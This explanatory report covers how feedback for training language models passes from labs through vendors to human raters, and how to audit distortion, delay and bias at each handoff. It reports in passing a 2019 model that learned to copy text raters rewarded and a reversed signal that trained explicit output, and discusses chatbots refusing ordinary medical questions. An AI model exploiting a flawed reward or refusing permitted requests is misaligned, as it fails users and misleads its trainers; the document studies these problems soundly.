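The clearest example of a sudden stop is Musen, a Mercor project for Meta on which raters tagged the contents of Instagram videos, among other tasks. *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* (Business Insider, 2025) cites two workers who said that more than 5,000 people were on the project at its peak. Workers had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year, but in November 2025 Mercor told them it was ending because of "project scope changes". Soon afterwards, Mercor offered them work on another project, Nova, for $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor called the information inaccurate but wouldn't say what was wrong with it, and Meta declined to comment.

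Meta's need for labels may hardly have changed when the number of workers on Musen fell from thousands to none, so that number may be a poor measure of demand. A worker who moved to Nova said that the tasks were the same, and Dzieza describes thousands of people joining the new project. Musen had also paused and restarted many times before it ended, which one worker said was to accommodate people in different time zones.

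Other stops had various causes. According to Business Insider, Elon Musk's xAI cut more than 500 data labellers in September 2025 as it moved towards better-paid specialists, and Scale cut a team of generalist contractors the following month. When Meta paused its work with Mercor after the security incident in 2026, contractors on Meta projects could no longer log hours, and a project lead told one group only that Mercor was reassessing the project's scope (WIRED, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026). Sama, a former contractor to Meta and OpenAI, blamed lawsuits for its collapse (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). In December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that works with leading labs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) connects the cuts to labs doing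 more of their data work themselves.

Demand can also shift between vendors while the total stays the same. When rival labs left Scale after Meta bought a stake in it, demand at Handshake tripled overnight. Both vendors saw a large, sudden change in demand, but the labs may have wanted as much data as before.

In other cases the need for data really does end. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to write three or four rubrics a week for questions the model couldn't answer, but by late 2025 the model had become so good that he was lucky to manage one. Everyone else on the project had the same difficulty, and the project closed. Unlike the continuing demand for nappies, a lab's demand for linguists may end once its model has learned enough from them.

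### Why there is no variance ratio

To calculate a variance ratio for this chain, a researcher would need weekly figures for the labelling work the lab needed and the work the vendor ordered from raters. Suppose that raters' hours on a project have a standard deviation of 40% of their average. If the standard deviation of the lab's own need is 20% of its average, the ratio is 4 and the chain amplifies strongly. At 40%, the ratio is 1. At 60%, it is only 0.44, and the vendor is protecting raters from even larger swings. Raters would see the same pauses and rushes in all three cases.

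Labs don't publish their demand. *Feeding the machine* found no good statistics on their spending, only rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025. Vendors' revenue is better known. Zhidongxi reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, but a half-year total doesn't show when work paused. Figures for a lab's planned spending are rare. *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, from the investment research company Sacra, reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back. However, that budget covered only one vendor, and Google could take the same work elsewhere. For now, only the labs and their vendors have the records needed to calculate the ratio.

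### Where the comparison is looser

The comparison with supply chains works less well for the raters' judgements, because a lab can train on the same label again, whereas a shop has to replace each pack of nappies it sells. The formulas for the bullwhip effect depend on firms refilling their stock, so they can't be applied directly to a lab's figures.

The units of feedback also change. In a supply chain, packs of nappies remain packs of nappies at every stage, but users' clicks become a sentence, then guidelines, then raters' choices and finally scores. A variance ratio makes sense only if it compares the same quantity before and after a handoff, such as the share of medical answers that people consider too cautious.

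Judgements can become more reliable on the way as well. Suppose that each rater picks the worse of two answers 30% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. If five raters judge the same pair and the vendor keeps the majority's choice, it will be wrong only about 16% of the time. (A bias that all five share would survive the vote.)

An expert rater may also know things that the user doesn't. OpenAI has released a set of medical test questions with a rubric for each. *Feeding the machine* describes one in which somebody asks about an unresponsive neighbour. The model earns credit for advising them to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for 16 other points. Few users could write that list. The woman with the painkiller question might be happy with just a number of hours, while a pharmacist would mark the answer down for leaving out the daily maximum. The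 pharmacist's label would differ from the woman's reaction because it contained more information, so an auditor shouldn't automatically count the difference as distortion.

As in a supply chain, people who see only a summary probably can't tell how much of it comes from the original complaints and how much is a margin that somebody added to be safe. Suppose the product team asks for a correction 30% stronger than the complaints justify. The data team adds another 30% when it writes the guidelines, and the vendor does the same when it trains the raters. The final instruction is then about 2.2 times as strong as the complaints justify, and "answer ordinary questions about doses" may have turned into "never refuse a medical question". Lee and colleagues describe this kind of double forecasting in supply chains, with orders instead of instructions. Applying it to feedback is an inference, and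 the 30% is invented, but an auditor can look for the pattern by comparing the original complaints with the instructions that raters received.

The theory gives no reason to think that noise must grow at every handoff. It also can't predict bias, such as raters preferring the wrong kind of answer, because it concerns only how widely orders swing. And it doesn't show that a shorter path is always better. Lee and colleagues point out that a manufacturer that sells directly to customers, as Dell did, avoids the distortion that distributors' forecasts create. A lab that trained directly on users' clicks would similarly avoid some misunderstandings, but it would lose the pharmacist's knowledge of safe doses.

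## Measuring loss, delay and amplification at each handoff

A pharmacist's label can differ from a user's reaction without either being wrong, so an auditor has to decide what the labels should match before measuring distortion. That depends on what the lab wants from its raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne describes three possible roles. Raters can *extend* the designers' judgement to new cases. They can give *evidence* about something the lab doesn't know, either a fact, such as a safe dose, or a community's views, such as which words people find offensive. Or they can hold *authority* as a representative group that decides on the public's behalf, which gives the lab a reason to comply even when it disagrees.

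Suppose a rater compares a one-line answer about painkiller doses with a longer one that tells the user to see a doctor first. The guidelines favour warnings, so she picks the longer answer. If her job is to apply the lab's judgement, the label is faithful. If the lab wanted her professional opinion as a pharmacist, and she thinks the warning is pointless, the same label is distorted. If she belongs to a panel that represents the public, one label isn't enough to tell, but the panel's labels misrepresent the public if 90% of them favour the longer answer when 70% of the public would choose the short one.

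The table adapts Coyne's scheme for an audit.

| Role | What to compare the labels with | What disagreement between raters means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Answers from the designers themselves | Probably a mistake or an unclear guideline |
| Evidence about facts | Independent evidence, such as official dosing advice | Probably a mistake by at least one rater |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative survey | Normal, and part of what the lab wants to know |
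| Authority | The decisions of a representative panel | Normal, though the lab needs a fair rule for settling it |

The right quality check depends on the raters' role. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if raters are meant to apply the researchers' judgement to more examples, but it would bias a panel meant to represent the public.

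Many labs may never have chosen a role. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that the methods often assume preferences are stable, universal and objective. Coyne notes that OpenAI told raters to check whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose standard to apply. He recommends splitting the work by question. In an answer about painkillers, for example, the dose is a matter of evidence about facts, while the tone is mostly the designers' choice. An auditor should get the lab's decision on each question in writing before measuring anything.

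### How loss accumulates

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is too cautious. Suppose that each handoff passes on the correct verdict with probability $a$, that mistakes are equally likely in both directions and that mistakes at different handoffs are independent. A handoff with $a = 0.5$ is a coin flip and passes on nothing. The useful part is therefore $2a - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect handoff and 0 for a coin flip, and it multiplies along the path:

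$$\text{final agreement} = \frac{1 + (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)\cdots(2a_m - 1)}{2}$$

*Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016) gives the equivalent formula for a signal that passes through a series of equally noisy channels. With three handoffs at 90% agreement, the product is $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and the final verdict matches the original about 76% of the time. With three at 80%, it matches about 61% of the time, not much better than chance. These calculations use assumed agreement rates because labs don't publish them for every handoff.

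An auditor can compare the formula with a direct test of the whole path. If three handoffs each score 90% but the final verdict matches the original only 70% of the time, the mistakes aren't independent. The handoffs are probably getting different cases wrong, so few mistakes cancel out.

Agreement rates can mislead when the answers that matter are rare, as they often are in safety work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and each handoff passes on the correct label 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe answers. After one handoff, the list of answers labeled dangerous contains 9 dangerous answers and 99 safe ones. After three, it contains about 8 dangerous answers and 242 safe ones. A reviewer who labels every answer safe is right 99% of the time but gives no information about which answers are dangerous.

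Measuring the two kinds of mistake separately fixes this. If a handoff wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe answers and misses a share $m$ of the dangerous ones, the useful part is $1 - f - m$, which also multiplies along the path. For the reviewer who never flags anything, it is $1 - 0 - 1 = 0$. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) studies such unequal errors in electronic circuits and shows that a noisy component can destroy almost all the information in a sufficiently rare signal.

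### What later stages can't restore

Under the data-processing inequality, if each stage sees only what the previous stage passed on, no stage can have more information about the original message than the one before it. Once the product team has reduced 40 conversations to "the model refuses too many medical questions", even a skilled vendor cannot recover which questions the users asked.

A stage can still add new information. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that information created along the way is unrelated to what earlier stages lost. A guideline writer who invents five sample questions makes the instructions more detailed, but the added details don't come from the users.

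The limit does not apply when a stage has its own source of knowledge, as an expert rater does. A pharmacist who has answered the same question from customers for ten years has learned what they want, even if she never reads the complaint. The chain formula may predict too much loss for such raters, so an auditor should compare their labels with an outside standard.

Losing information can also be worth it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and that processing can make information more usable for observers with less. A product manager can't read 40,000 conversations, so a good one-page summary may improve her decisions even though it contains less information. The auditor therefore checks whether the summary left out anything the next person needed.

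### What voting can and can't fix

If three raters make mistakes independently, taking their majority vote reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) derives the formula for a bit sent three times over a noisy line, where voting reduces an error rate of $p$ to $3p^2 - 2p^3$. Voting at all three handoffs in the 90% example would raise the final agreement from 76% to 92%. But companies usually have several people do the same job only at the rating stage, while one product manager writes the summary and one data lead approves the guidelines. Voting among the raters alone raises the final agreement only to about 80%.

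Voting among raters doesn't remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers what would happen if stressful working conditions changed raters' judgements. If 20% of labels come from raters whose conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the rate at which comforting answers are chosen across the whole dataset rises by 3 percentage points. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't show that this has happened at any lab.

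Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If raters work in teams of $n$ and the correlation between teammates' judgements is $\rho$, the number of raters has to be divided by

$$1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

With teams of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. On an evenly split question, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 14. The lab could not then distinguish the 3-point lean from sampling error, but it would still train on it. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters. Correlation also matters with only two raters. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which used two people to check an AI judge, assumed a correlation of 0.5 between them. On that assumption, the second person reduces the variance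 by a quarter instead of a half.

### Separating gain from noise

Suppose an auditor is checking whether the path amplifies complaints about caution. The input is the weekly share of medical answers that users consider too cautious, and the output is the weekly share that raters mark as too cautious. The input has a variance of 4 (a typical swing of 2 percentage points) and the output has a variance of 9 (3 points). The variance ratio is 2.25, which looks like strong amplification.

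If the noise is unrelated to the input, the output variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var(output)} = \text{gain}^2 \times \mathrm{Var(input)} + \mathrm{Var(added\ noise)}$$

The auditor plots each week's output against the input that led to it and fits a straight line, whose slope estimates the gain. If the slope is 1.2, the input variance is 4 and the output variance is 9, then the input accounts for $1.2^2 \times 4 = 5.76$ of the output variance, and the other 3.24 is noise.

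Chance may explain nearly all the noise. If the average share is 20% and the raters label 500 answers a week, random variation in which answers they receive produces a variance of 3.2. The only overreaction would then be the 20% by which the gain exceeds 1. With a gain of 0.8, the variance ratio could still be 2.25, but the handoff would be weakening the users' signal and adding a lot of noise. In that case, labelling more answers would help, but reducing the response would make things worse.

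Noise in the input causes a different error. Suppose the auditor estimates the users' share from a weekly sample of 1,600 conversations. Sampling error then raises the input's variance from 4 to 5, and the fitted gain falls from 1.2 to 0.96, so a handoff that amplifies would seem neutral. Smaller samples make the error worse, so the auditor should estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from the input's variance before calculating the gain.

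Supply chain researchers also have trouble measuring amplification. Chen and Lee (2012), in *Bullwhip Effect Measurement and Its Implications*, show that the usual variance ratio combines the effects of limited capacity, batch ordering and seasonal demand. Chen, Luo and Shang (2017), in *Measuring the bullwhip effect*, note that theorists usually study orders, while most empirical researchers use shipments and sales. Similarly, if a lab suddenly orders 5,000 comparisons from pharmacists and the vendor can find only a few, the labels arrive slowly and evenly, and an auditor who counts deliveries will miss the jump in orders.

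Other problems come from how auditors group the data. Fransoo and Wouters, in *Measuring the bullwhip effect in the supply chain*, warn about aggregating data and about isolating one supply chain from its wider network. A lab should therefore add up its orders across all vendors but calculate the gain separately for each topic, because a rise in medical complaints and a fall in legal ones can cancel out in the total.

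Gains multiply along the path, so later handoffs can amplify noise from earlier ones. This is a reason to reduce noise near the start first.

### Measuring delay

For each complaint, the lab should record when every team received it, started work on it and passed it on. Extra staff or more frequent meetings may shorten the waiting time between receiving a complaint and starting work. The working time, from starting work to passing the complaint on, may be harder to cut without losing quality.

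Averaging only finished cases understates the delay, because it leaves out complaints that are still waiting and those that nobody will ever act on. If 60 of 100 complaints led to a change after an average of 12 weeks and the other 40 have been open for at least 30 weeks, the average delay across all 100 is at least 19 weeks. The auditor should also report the open cases and their ages.

Timestamps can't track individual complaints once somebody merges many of them into one sentence. The auditor can instead compare two weekly series, such as the share of users who complain about medical refusals and the share of new guideline text that deals with them. The auditor shifts the second series back one week at a time to find the lag at which the two match best. That lag, say six weeks, is a rough estimate of the delay.

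This method can easily produce false results. Two series that both rise all year will correlate at almost any lag, so comparing week-to-week changes is better. Even then, with 26 pairs of weekly figures, two unrelated series have a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than about 0.39 in either direction. An auditor who tries 12 lags has up to about a 46% chance of finding at least one correlation that strong. A news story about painkillers might also raise complaints and prompt new guidelines at the same time, without either causing the other. Timestamps are more reliable where they exist.

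### An audit with test items

The most direct way to measure loss is to send test items with known answers along the whole path. For the painkiller problem, an auditor could write 200 mock conversations and add all 200 to the real ones that the product team reads. The chatbot would refuse an ordinary question about doses in half of them, and rightly refuse someone who seems to be planning an overdose in the rest.

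The test items are soon summarized, so the auditor can't follow them individually. Instead, at each handoff, people who haven't seen the originals read only the document that the next team will receive and judge whether each of the 200 refusals was right. If readers of the product team's notes get 95% right and readers of the final guidelines get 70%, most of the loss happened while the data team was writing. The readers need about as much medical knowledge as the next team, or the test will measure their lack of knowledge instead of the loss. Later, the raters judge the same items mixed in with their normal work. Vendors and raters should know that tests take place, but not which items are tests. The data team must remove the mock items before training.

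Only some questions have known answers. If the lab wants to learn what the public finds offensive, the right result for an item might be that 60% say yes, and the auditor has to check whether the labels reproduce that share.

A second test is to have the lab, the vendor's reviewers and the raters judge the same items independently. Suppose the reviewers agree with the raters on 92% of the items but with the lab's staff on only 75%. By the chain formula, the lab and the raters should agree on about 71%. The vendor's own checks would look excellent because its reviewers and raters interpret the guidelines the same way, and the likely problem is the handoff from the lab to the vendor. Having a few users judge the items too would show whether the lab has also misread users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a related problem, in which a lab tests its reward model on held-back labels from the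 same raters and a bias those raters share looks like accuracy.

Comparing raters with an expert detects careless ones best on items where most careful people agree. Under the model of Liu and colleagues, when 60% of careful people would prefer answer A, two careful people agree only 52% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin agrees with an expert 50% of the time. When 95% would prefer A, careful people agree about 90% of the time, while the coin-flipper still agrees with the expert only 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest having raters judge some items twice, which works even when tastes differ. In an example based on their formula, a rater who pays attention to 80% of tasks gives the same answer twice about 86% of the time, while one who pays attention to 95% does so about 93% of the time.

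*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds two variations. Rewording an item shows whether the answer depends on the wording, and swapping the order of two replies shows whether it depends on their position. None of these checks can catch a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "kind" when the lab means "informative", but interviews about how raters understood the question can. Simply dropping inconsistent raters is risky. In one dataset, they tended to rate content as less harmful, and removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

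All of this requires each label to carry a code for the rater, the vendor, the time and the version of the guidelines. The rater codes matter even if nobody plans to judge individuals. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that taking each rater's habits across items into account raised the ideal number of raters from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. Without the codes, a lab could not account for these habits and would probably be too confident in its results. Dates and versions let an auditor check whether the labels shifted on the day a new guideline or vendor started.

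### How many items are enough

At 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 test items and about 3 with 400. A hundred items are enough to find a handoff that works badly, but not to rank two that work fairly well. To tell 90% from 85% reliably, an auditor needs nearly 700 separate items for each handoff, or fewer if both handoffs process the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test that compares AI judges with human raters on 20 datasets. Judges that passed with 300 items usually passed with about 100, but the exact score kept changing as the number of items grew.

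Small errors accumulate when the auditor multiplies agreement estimates from several handoffs. If three handoffs each have an estimated agreement of 90%, and the true figure for each could be anywhere from 84% to 96%, agreement across the whole path could be anywhere from 59% to 88%. Testing the whole path directly gives a more precise answer.

Checking individual raters takes much more work. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to judge one rater reliably. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that could mean redoing up to half of the week's work. Far fewer labels were enough on the fourth dataset, where one answer was usually clearly better. Measuring rare failures also takes many items. If a path handles 300 dangerous test items without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

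A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who was sampled. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) compared samples of 100, 300 and 600 judgements with its full set of 800 and found that the larger samples came closer to the full result. The paper treats the full set as representative of all users, but the comparison can't show that, because the samples would also have converged on the full result if all 800 judgements shared a bias.

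### Trying a change in some teams first

Suppose a lab wants to attach users' original complaints to the guidelines so that raters can see what went wrong. If it does this everywhere at once and the labels improve, it won't know whether the complaints were the reason, because a new model, clearer guidelines or more experienced raters could have had the same effect.

A lab can better measure the effect of a change by introducing it in some teams first and comparing them with the rest. For example, a lab with 12 teams that each handle one topic might pick six at random to adopt the change. Over two months, agreement between labels and a panel of users rises from 70% to 80% in those six teams and from 70% to 74% in the others. The best estimate of the effect is 6 points, not 10, because agreement rose 4 points even without the change. The remaining teams can adopt the change later, and a similar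 rise then would strengthen the evidence that it works.

The trial should measure labels rather than the chatbot's behaviour, because labels from all 12 teams usually train the same model. No rater should work for both groups, or they will carry what they learned from the complaints into the other teams. The lab should choose the measure in advance and also track possible harm, for example by checking how often raters now accept a direct answer to someone who seems to be planning an overdose.

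The number of teams limits what the trial can show, however many labels each team produces. If six of 12 teams are drawn at random to get the change, there are 924 possible draws, so the chance of picking the six that would have improved most anyway is one in 924. With only six teams, there are 20 ways to draw three, so even if the change had no effect, the three teams that got it would still improve most one time in 20.

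## What changes between the lab, the vendor and the rater

The closest published comparison comes from IBM, although its researchers didn't assign raters to the two groups at random. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) gave the same work to seven in-house raters and 40 at an outside vendor, and followed both groups for about a year.

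The raters wrote test conversations for chatbots that look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A rater asked a question, checked the passages the chatbot had found, searched for better ones and corrected the answer. IBM wanted hard conversations, in which the chatbot often went wrong and each question needed new passages.

In-house raters could reach the researchers by Slack, email or video call and got immediate, personal replies. External raters couldn't contact the researchers, so their questions went to an intermediary at the vendor, who met the researchers once a week, received the answers in a batch and decided how to pass them on.

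In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers asked both for harder ones, revised the instruction slides, and added hints and a final checklist to the software. The in-house raters also got meetings and a short practice round with live feedback. The table gives averages per conversation for the pilot and the main phase.

| | Pilot: in-house | Pilot: external | Main phase: in-house | Main phase: external |
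|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 53 | 33 | 127 | 491 |
| Questions asked | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Answers the rater edited | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Accepted at review | – | – | 87% | 69% |

The two groups were nearly equal at first but far apart by the end. Longer in-house conversations account for more than half of the gap in edits and passages. The groups are closer per question. In-house raters edited about 92% of the chatbot's answers in the main phase and external raters about 71%, compared with 41% and 28% in the pilot. The researchers' main correction therefore seems to have reached the external raters through the intermediary, though the new hints may also have raised the edit rates. Conversation length still matters for IBM's purpose because later questions tend to be harder for a chatbot.

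The table makes the external group look better than it was in one respect, because it includes only the 491 conversations left after the vendor's own quality team rejected 309 of 800. In-house reviewers then accepted 69% of the 251 they checked. If those 251 were typical, only about 42% of the conversations the external raters wrote would have passed both checks.

The vendor's advantage was volume. Over the study, external raters wrote about 5,000 conversations and in-house raters about 1,500. External raters were also faster, taking 30 to 45 minutes per conversation instead of 60 to 75. But when time spent on rejected conversations is included, at the midpoint of each range, external raters spent roughly 89 minutes for every conversation that passed, and in-house raters spent 78.

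### What else could explain the gap

IBM paid the in-house raters by the hour and the external ones per accepted conversation, so an extra question took an external rater more time but earned no extra money. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages quantity over quality. Since so much of the gap comes from length, pay could account for a large part of it.

The groups also differed in experience. Five of the seven in-house raters had done such work for at least five years, while 16 of the 24 external raters who answered a survey had done it for less than three. Experience probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the two groups did about equally well in the pilot, but the pilot task may have been too easy to show a difference in skill.

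The 87% and 69% are open to doubt as well, because the in-house raters reviewed both groups' work and may have preferred their own. Acceptance at review also seems to be a rough measure of quality. As a check, the researchers looked at the automatic warnings that the software attached to conversations with problems such as too few different passages. Of the external conversations that reviewers rejected, 74% had a warning, but so did 60% of those they accepted. Reviewers also accepted 72% of conversations written by a language model, slightly more than the 69% for external raters, even though the model's conversations drew on fewer passages.

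Finally, IBM's study can't show how much a vendor's intermediary changes preference labels, because its raters wrote conversations instead of choosing between two answers. Raters who took less care over a conversation left visible traces, such as fewer edits. A preference label is a single click, and it looks the same whether the rater spent ten minutes on it or ten seconds.

The study's best evidence about communication concerns what raters told researchers. The external raters sent back no comments on the training materials. Yet in-house raters had already raised many of the problems that appeared in the external raters' early conversations, such as how to find different passages for each question. The researchers used the in-house complaints to rewrite the guidelines for both groups. Without the seven in-house raters, they would have seen the mistakes but not the confusion behind them.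 Differences in pay don't obviously explain why the external raters sent no comments.

Some raters were still confused after a lot of practice. In the survey, three of the ten external raters who had written more than 100 conversations didn't put the steps of the task in the right order, while all seven in-house raters did. The groups are so small that the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people can repeat a misunderstanding for months if nobody talks to them about it.

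### The raters who liked copying

OpenAI had a similar problem in some of the earliest work on training language models from preferences. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues set out to train a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They sent Scale AI brief instructions and about 100 examples, and Scale's raters picked the best of four summaries 60,000 times for each kind of text.

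The resulting model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. They also preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human summary in 97% of Reddit cases and 89% of news cases. The researchers concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn.

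This is partly because raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries of each kind and found 26 and 29 accurate. They also suspected that some raters looked mainly for copied text because it was a quick way to check a summary.

Scale's quality control could not easily have caught the problem. The company taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected items they agreed on, and mixed these into the freelancers' work as tests. It only sometimes compared labels with OpenAI's own. A freelancer therefore passed mainly by agreeing with Scale's trusted raters. If those raters had misunderstood what OpenAI wanted, Scale would have kept the freelancers who shared the misunderstanding.

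After the project, the researchers measured agreement on a sample of the Reddit items. Two researchers picked the same summary 61% of the time, two of Scale's raters did so 46% of the time, and a researcher and a rater did so 38% of the time. Random picking would give 25%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and raters, apparently because it repeats the figure for pairs of raters.) The raters seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the gap between 46% and 38% could be due to chance.

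The raters also had no way to raise an alarm. One night, a programming error reversed the training signal on a different task, continuing stories cheerfully. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the reversed signal taught the model to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested a way for raters to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production.

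### Closer contact in 2020

Many of the same researchers tried again the following year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They blamed the earlier mismatch partly on how they had collected the labels. They still found raters through the vendors Scale and Lionbridge and the freelance site Upwork, but they now dealt with the raters directly.

OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters and discussed disagreements before writing the full instructions. New raters had paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters then worked for an hourly wage on a website OpenAI had built. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call. OpenAI kept measuring how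 often each rater agreed with its staff and dismissed those who performed worst.

On the comparisons that researchers had labelled most often, raters agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would now agree 50% of the time, because there were two summaries instead of four, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. A rough correction is to ask how far agreement gets from chance towards perfection:

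$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

| | 2019, Reddit summaries | 2020, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher and rater | 17% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |

The researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, so the task probably hadn't become much easier. The raters' judgments had moved closer to the researchers'. The estimate for all the training data is lower, at 73% raw agreement or 46% corrected for chance, but still far above the 2019 level.

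It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from contact, because OpenAI had also introduced paid training and stricter selection. It also collected labels in large batches, which gave it time to find bad work, whereas in 2019 Scale sometimes identified a poor rater only after that person's labels had trained the reward model. OpenAI still kept up the contact for InstructGPT, and Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that its researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

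The 2020 figures also suggest how much agreement a lab can reasonably demand. Raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient raters judged the hardest cases, and about 85% of the time when the best raters judged the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed with each other about 95% of the time. Much of the researchers' ordinary disagreement therefore probably came from missed details or unclear criteria, which a conversation can fix, rather than from lasting differences in taste.

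Comparable figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Newer papers may instead report agreement among raters. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic method for generating preference data, reports that human raters agreed with each other almost 80% of the time on 300 samples. This shows that the raters were fairly consistent, but not that they judged what the researchers wanted.

### Working without knowing the client

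On many commercial projects, codenames and secrecy rules hide the client's identity from raters. According to a Chinese version of Dzieza's report, which 科技迷M published in 2026 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), one Mercor agreement lets workers say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. The report also describes some workers who are so afraid of breaking the rules that they invent codenames for the codenames, such as "Poe" for a project called Raven, to use on public forums.

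Other workers spent days role-playing the staff of an invented company and producing its emails, minutes and forecasts. They could only guess how many people were on the project, though a team name like "Management Consulting World No. 133" suggested hundreds or perhaps thousands.

There is no good measurement of how much this secrecy changes labels, but it could change them. A pharmacist comparing two answers about painkillers would probably judge them differently for hospital staff than for the public. If nobody tells her who will use the chatbot, she has to guess, and a thousand pharmacists may make the same guess. Some secrecy is useful, since raters who know which company's model wrote an answer might favour it, but a lab can hide the models' names and still explain who the users are.

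### Guidelines and standards that move

Secrecy makes changes to the guidelines harder to follow, because raters don't learn the reason for them. The former content marketer who came to Mercor through a LinkedIn post eventually joined a project almost identical to her first, except that she also had to find questions the model couldn't answer, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

Workers' training doesn't always keep up with such changes. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they didn't have adequate training. This figure may not hold for preference raters in general, because the respondents include people who rate search results, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

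When a lab revises its guidelines partway through a batch, the combined labels can reflect a policy that neither version describes. Suppose raters produce 2,000 labels under guidelines that lead them to prefer a refusal 60% of the time. The lab then revises the guidelines, and raters prefer a refusal in only 20% of the next 3,000 comparisons. In the combined data, refusals win 36% of the time. The reward model will learn something between the two policies unless the lab separates the labels by version.

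Standards can also drift while the guidelines stay the same. In an early version of the 2019 project, raters scored each summary from 1 to 10, and the scores shifted during training as raters got used to the model's new output. This was one reason the researchers switched to comparisons. In 2020 the researchers watched for drift by including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches. A change in how often raters preferred one source would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

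### Time targets and scores

In the union's survey, more than half of the workers with target times for their tasks felt that the targets were often too short for accurate work. Dzieza spoke to a retail expert who was writing questions to defeat a model. The time she was allowed per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

On Mercor's projects, software called Insightful records working time to the second and prompts people who haven't typed for a few minutes to confirm they are still working. 科技迷M describes a television writer who feared he would lose his place on a project if he seemed slow. He switched the software off while he read the instructions, and when he ran over the time limit, he finished the task unpaid.

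Underreported hours make the vendor's records unreliable. If a task takes five hours and workers log only four, it will look like a four-hour task. If the vendor then uses those records to set the next target, honest workers will seem slow, and more people will have a reason to hide their hours. There is no proof that any vendor sets targets this way, but an auditor who wants to know whether raters have enough time shouldn't rely on the logged hours.

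Short time targets probably affect some judgements more than others. A rater in a hurry can still see which answer is longer or better laid out, but checking a dose against official advice takes several minutes. Raters may then favour qualities that are quick to judge, as Scale's raters may have done when they rewarded copied sentences.

Vendors defend the monitoring. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that contractors have to install time-tracking software so the company can make sure they aren't cutting corners. Vendors also told Dzieza that they need it to record hours accurately.

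Workers often don't know how vendors score them. A Longreads extract from Dzieza's report refers to each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". A rater who can't see the criteria may play safe, for example by choosing the answer a reviewer is most likely to accept. This is an inference, and such behavior would be hard to detect because the rater's labels would agree with the reviewer's.

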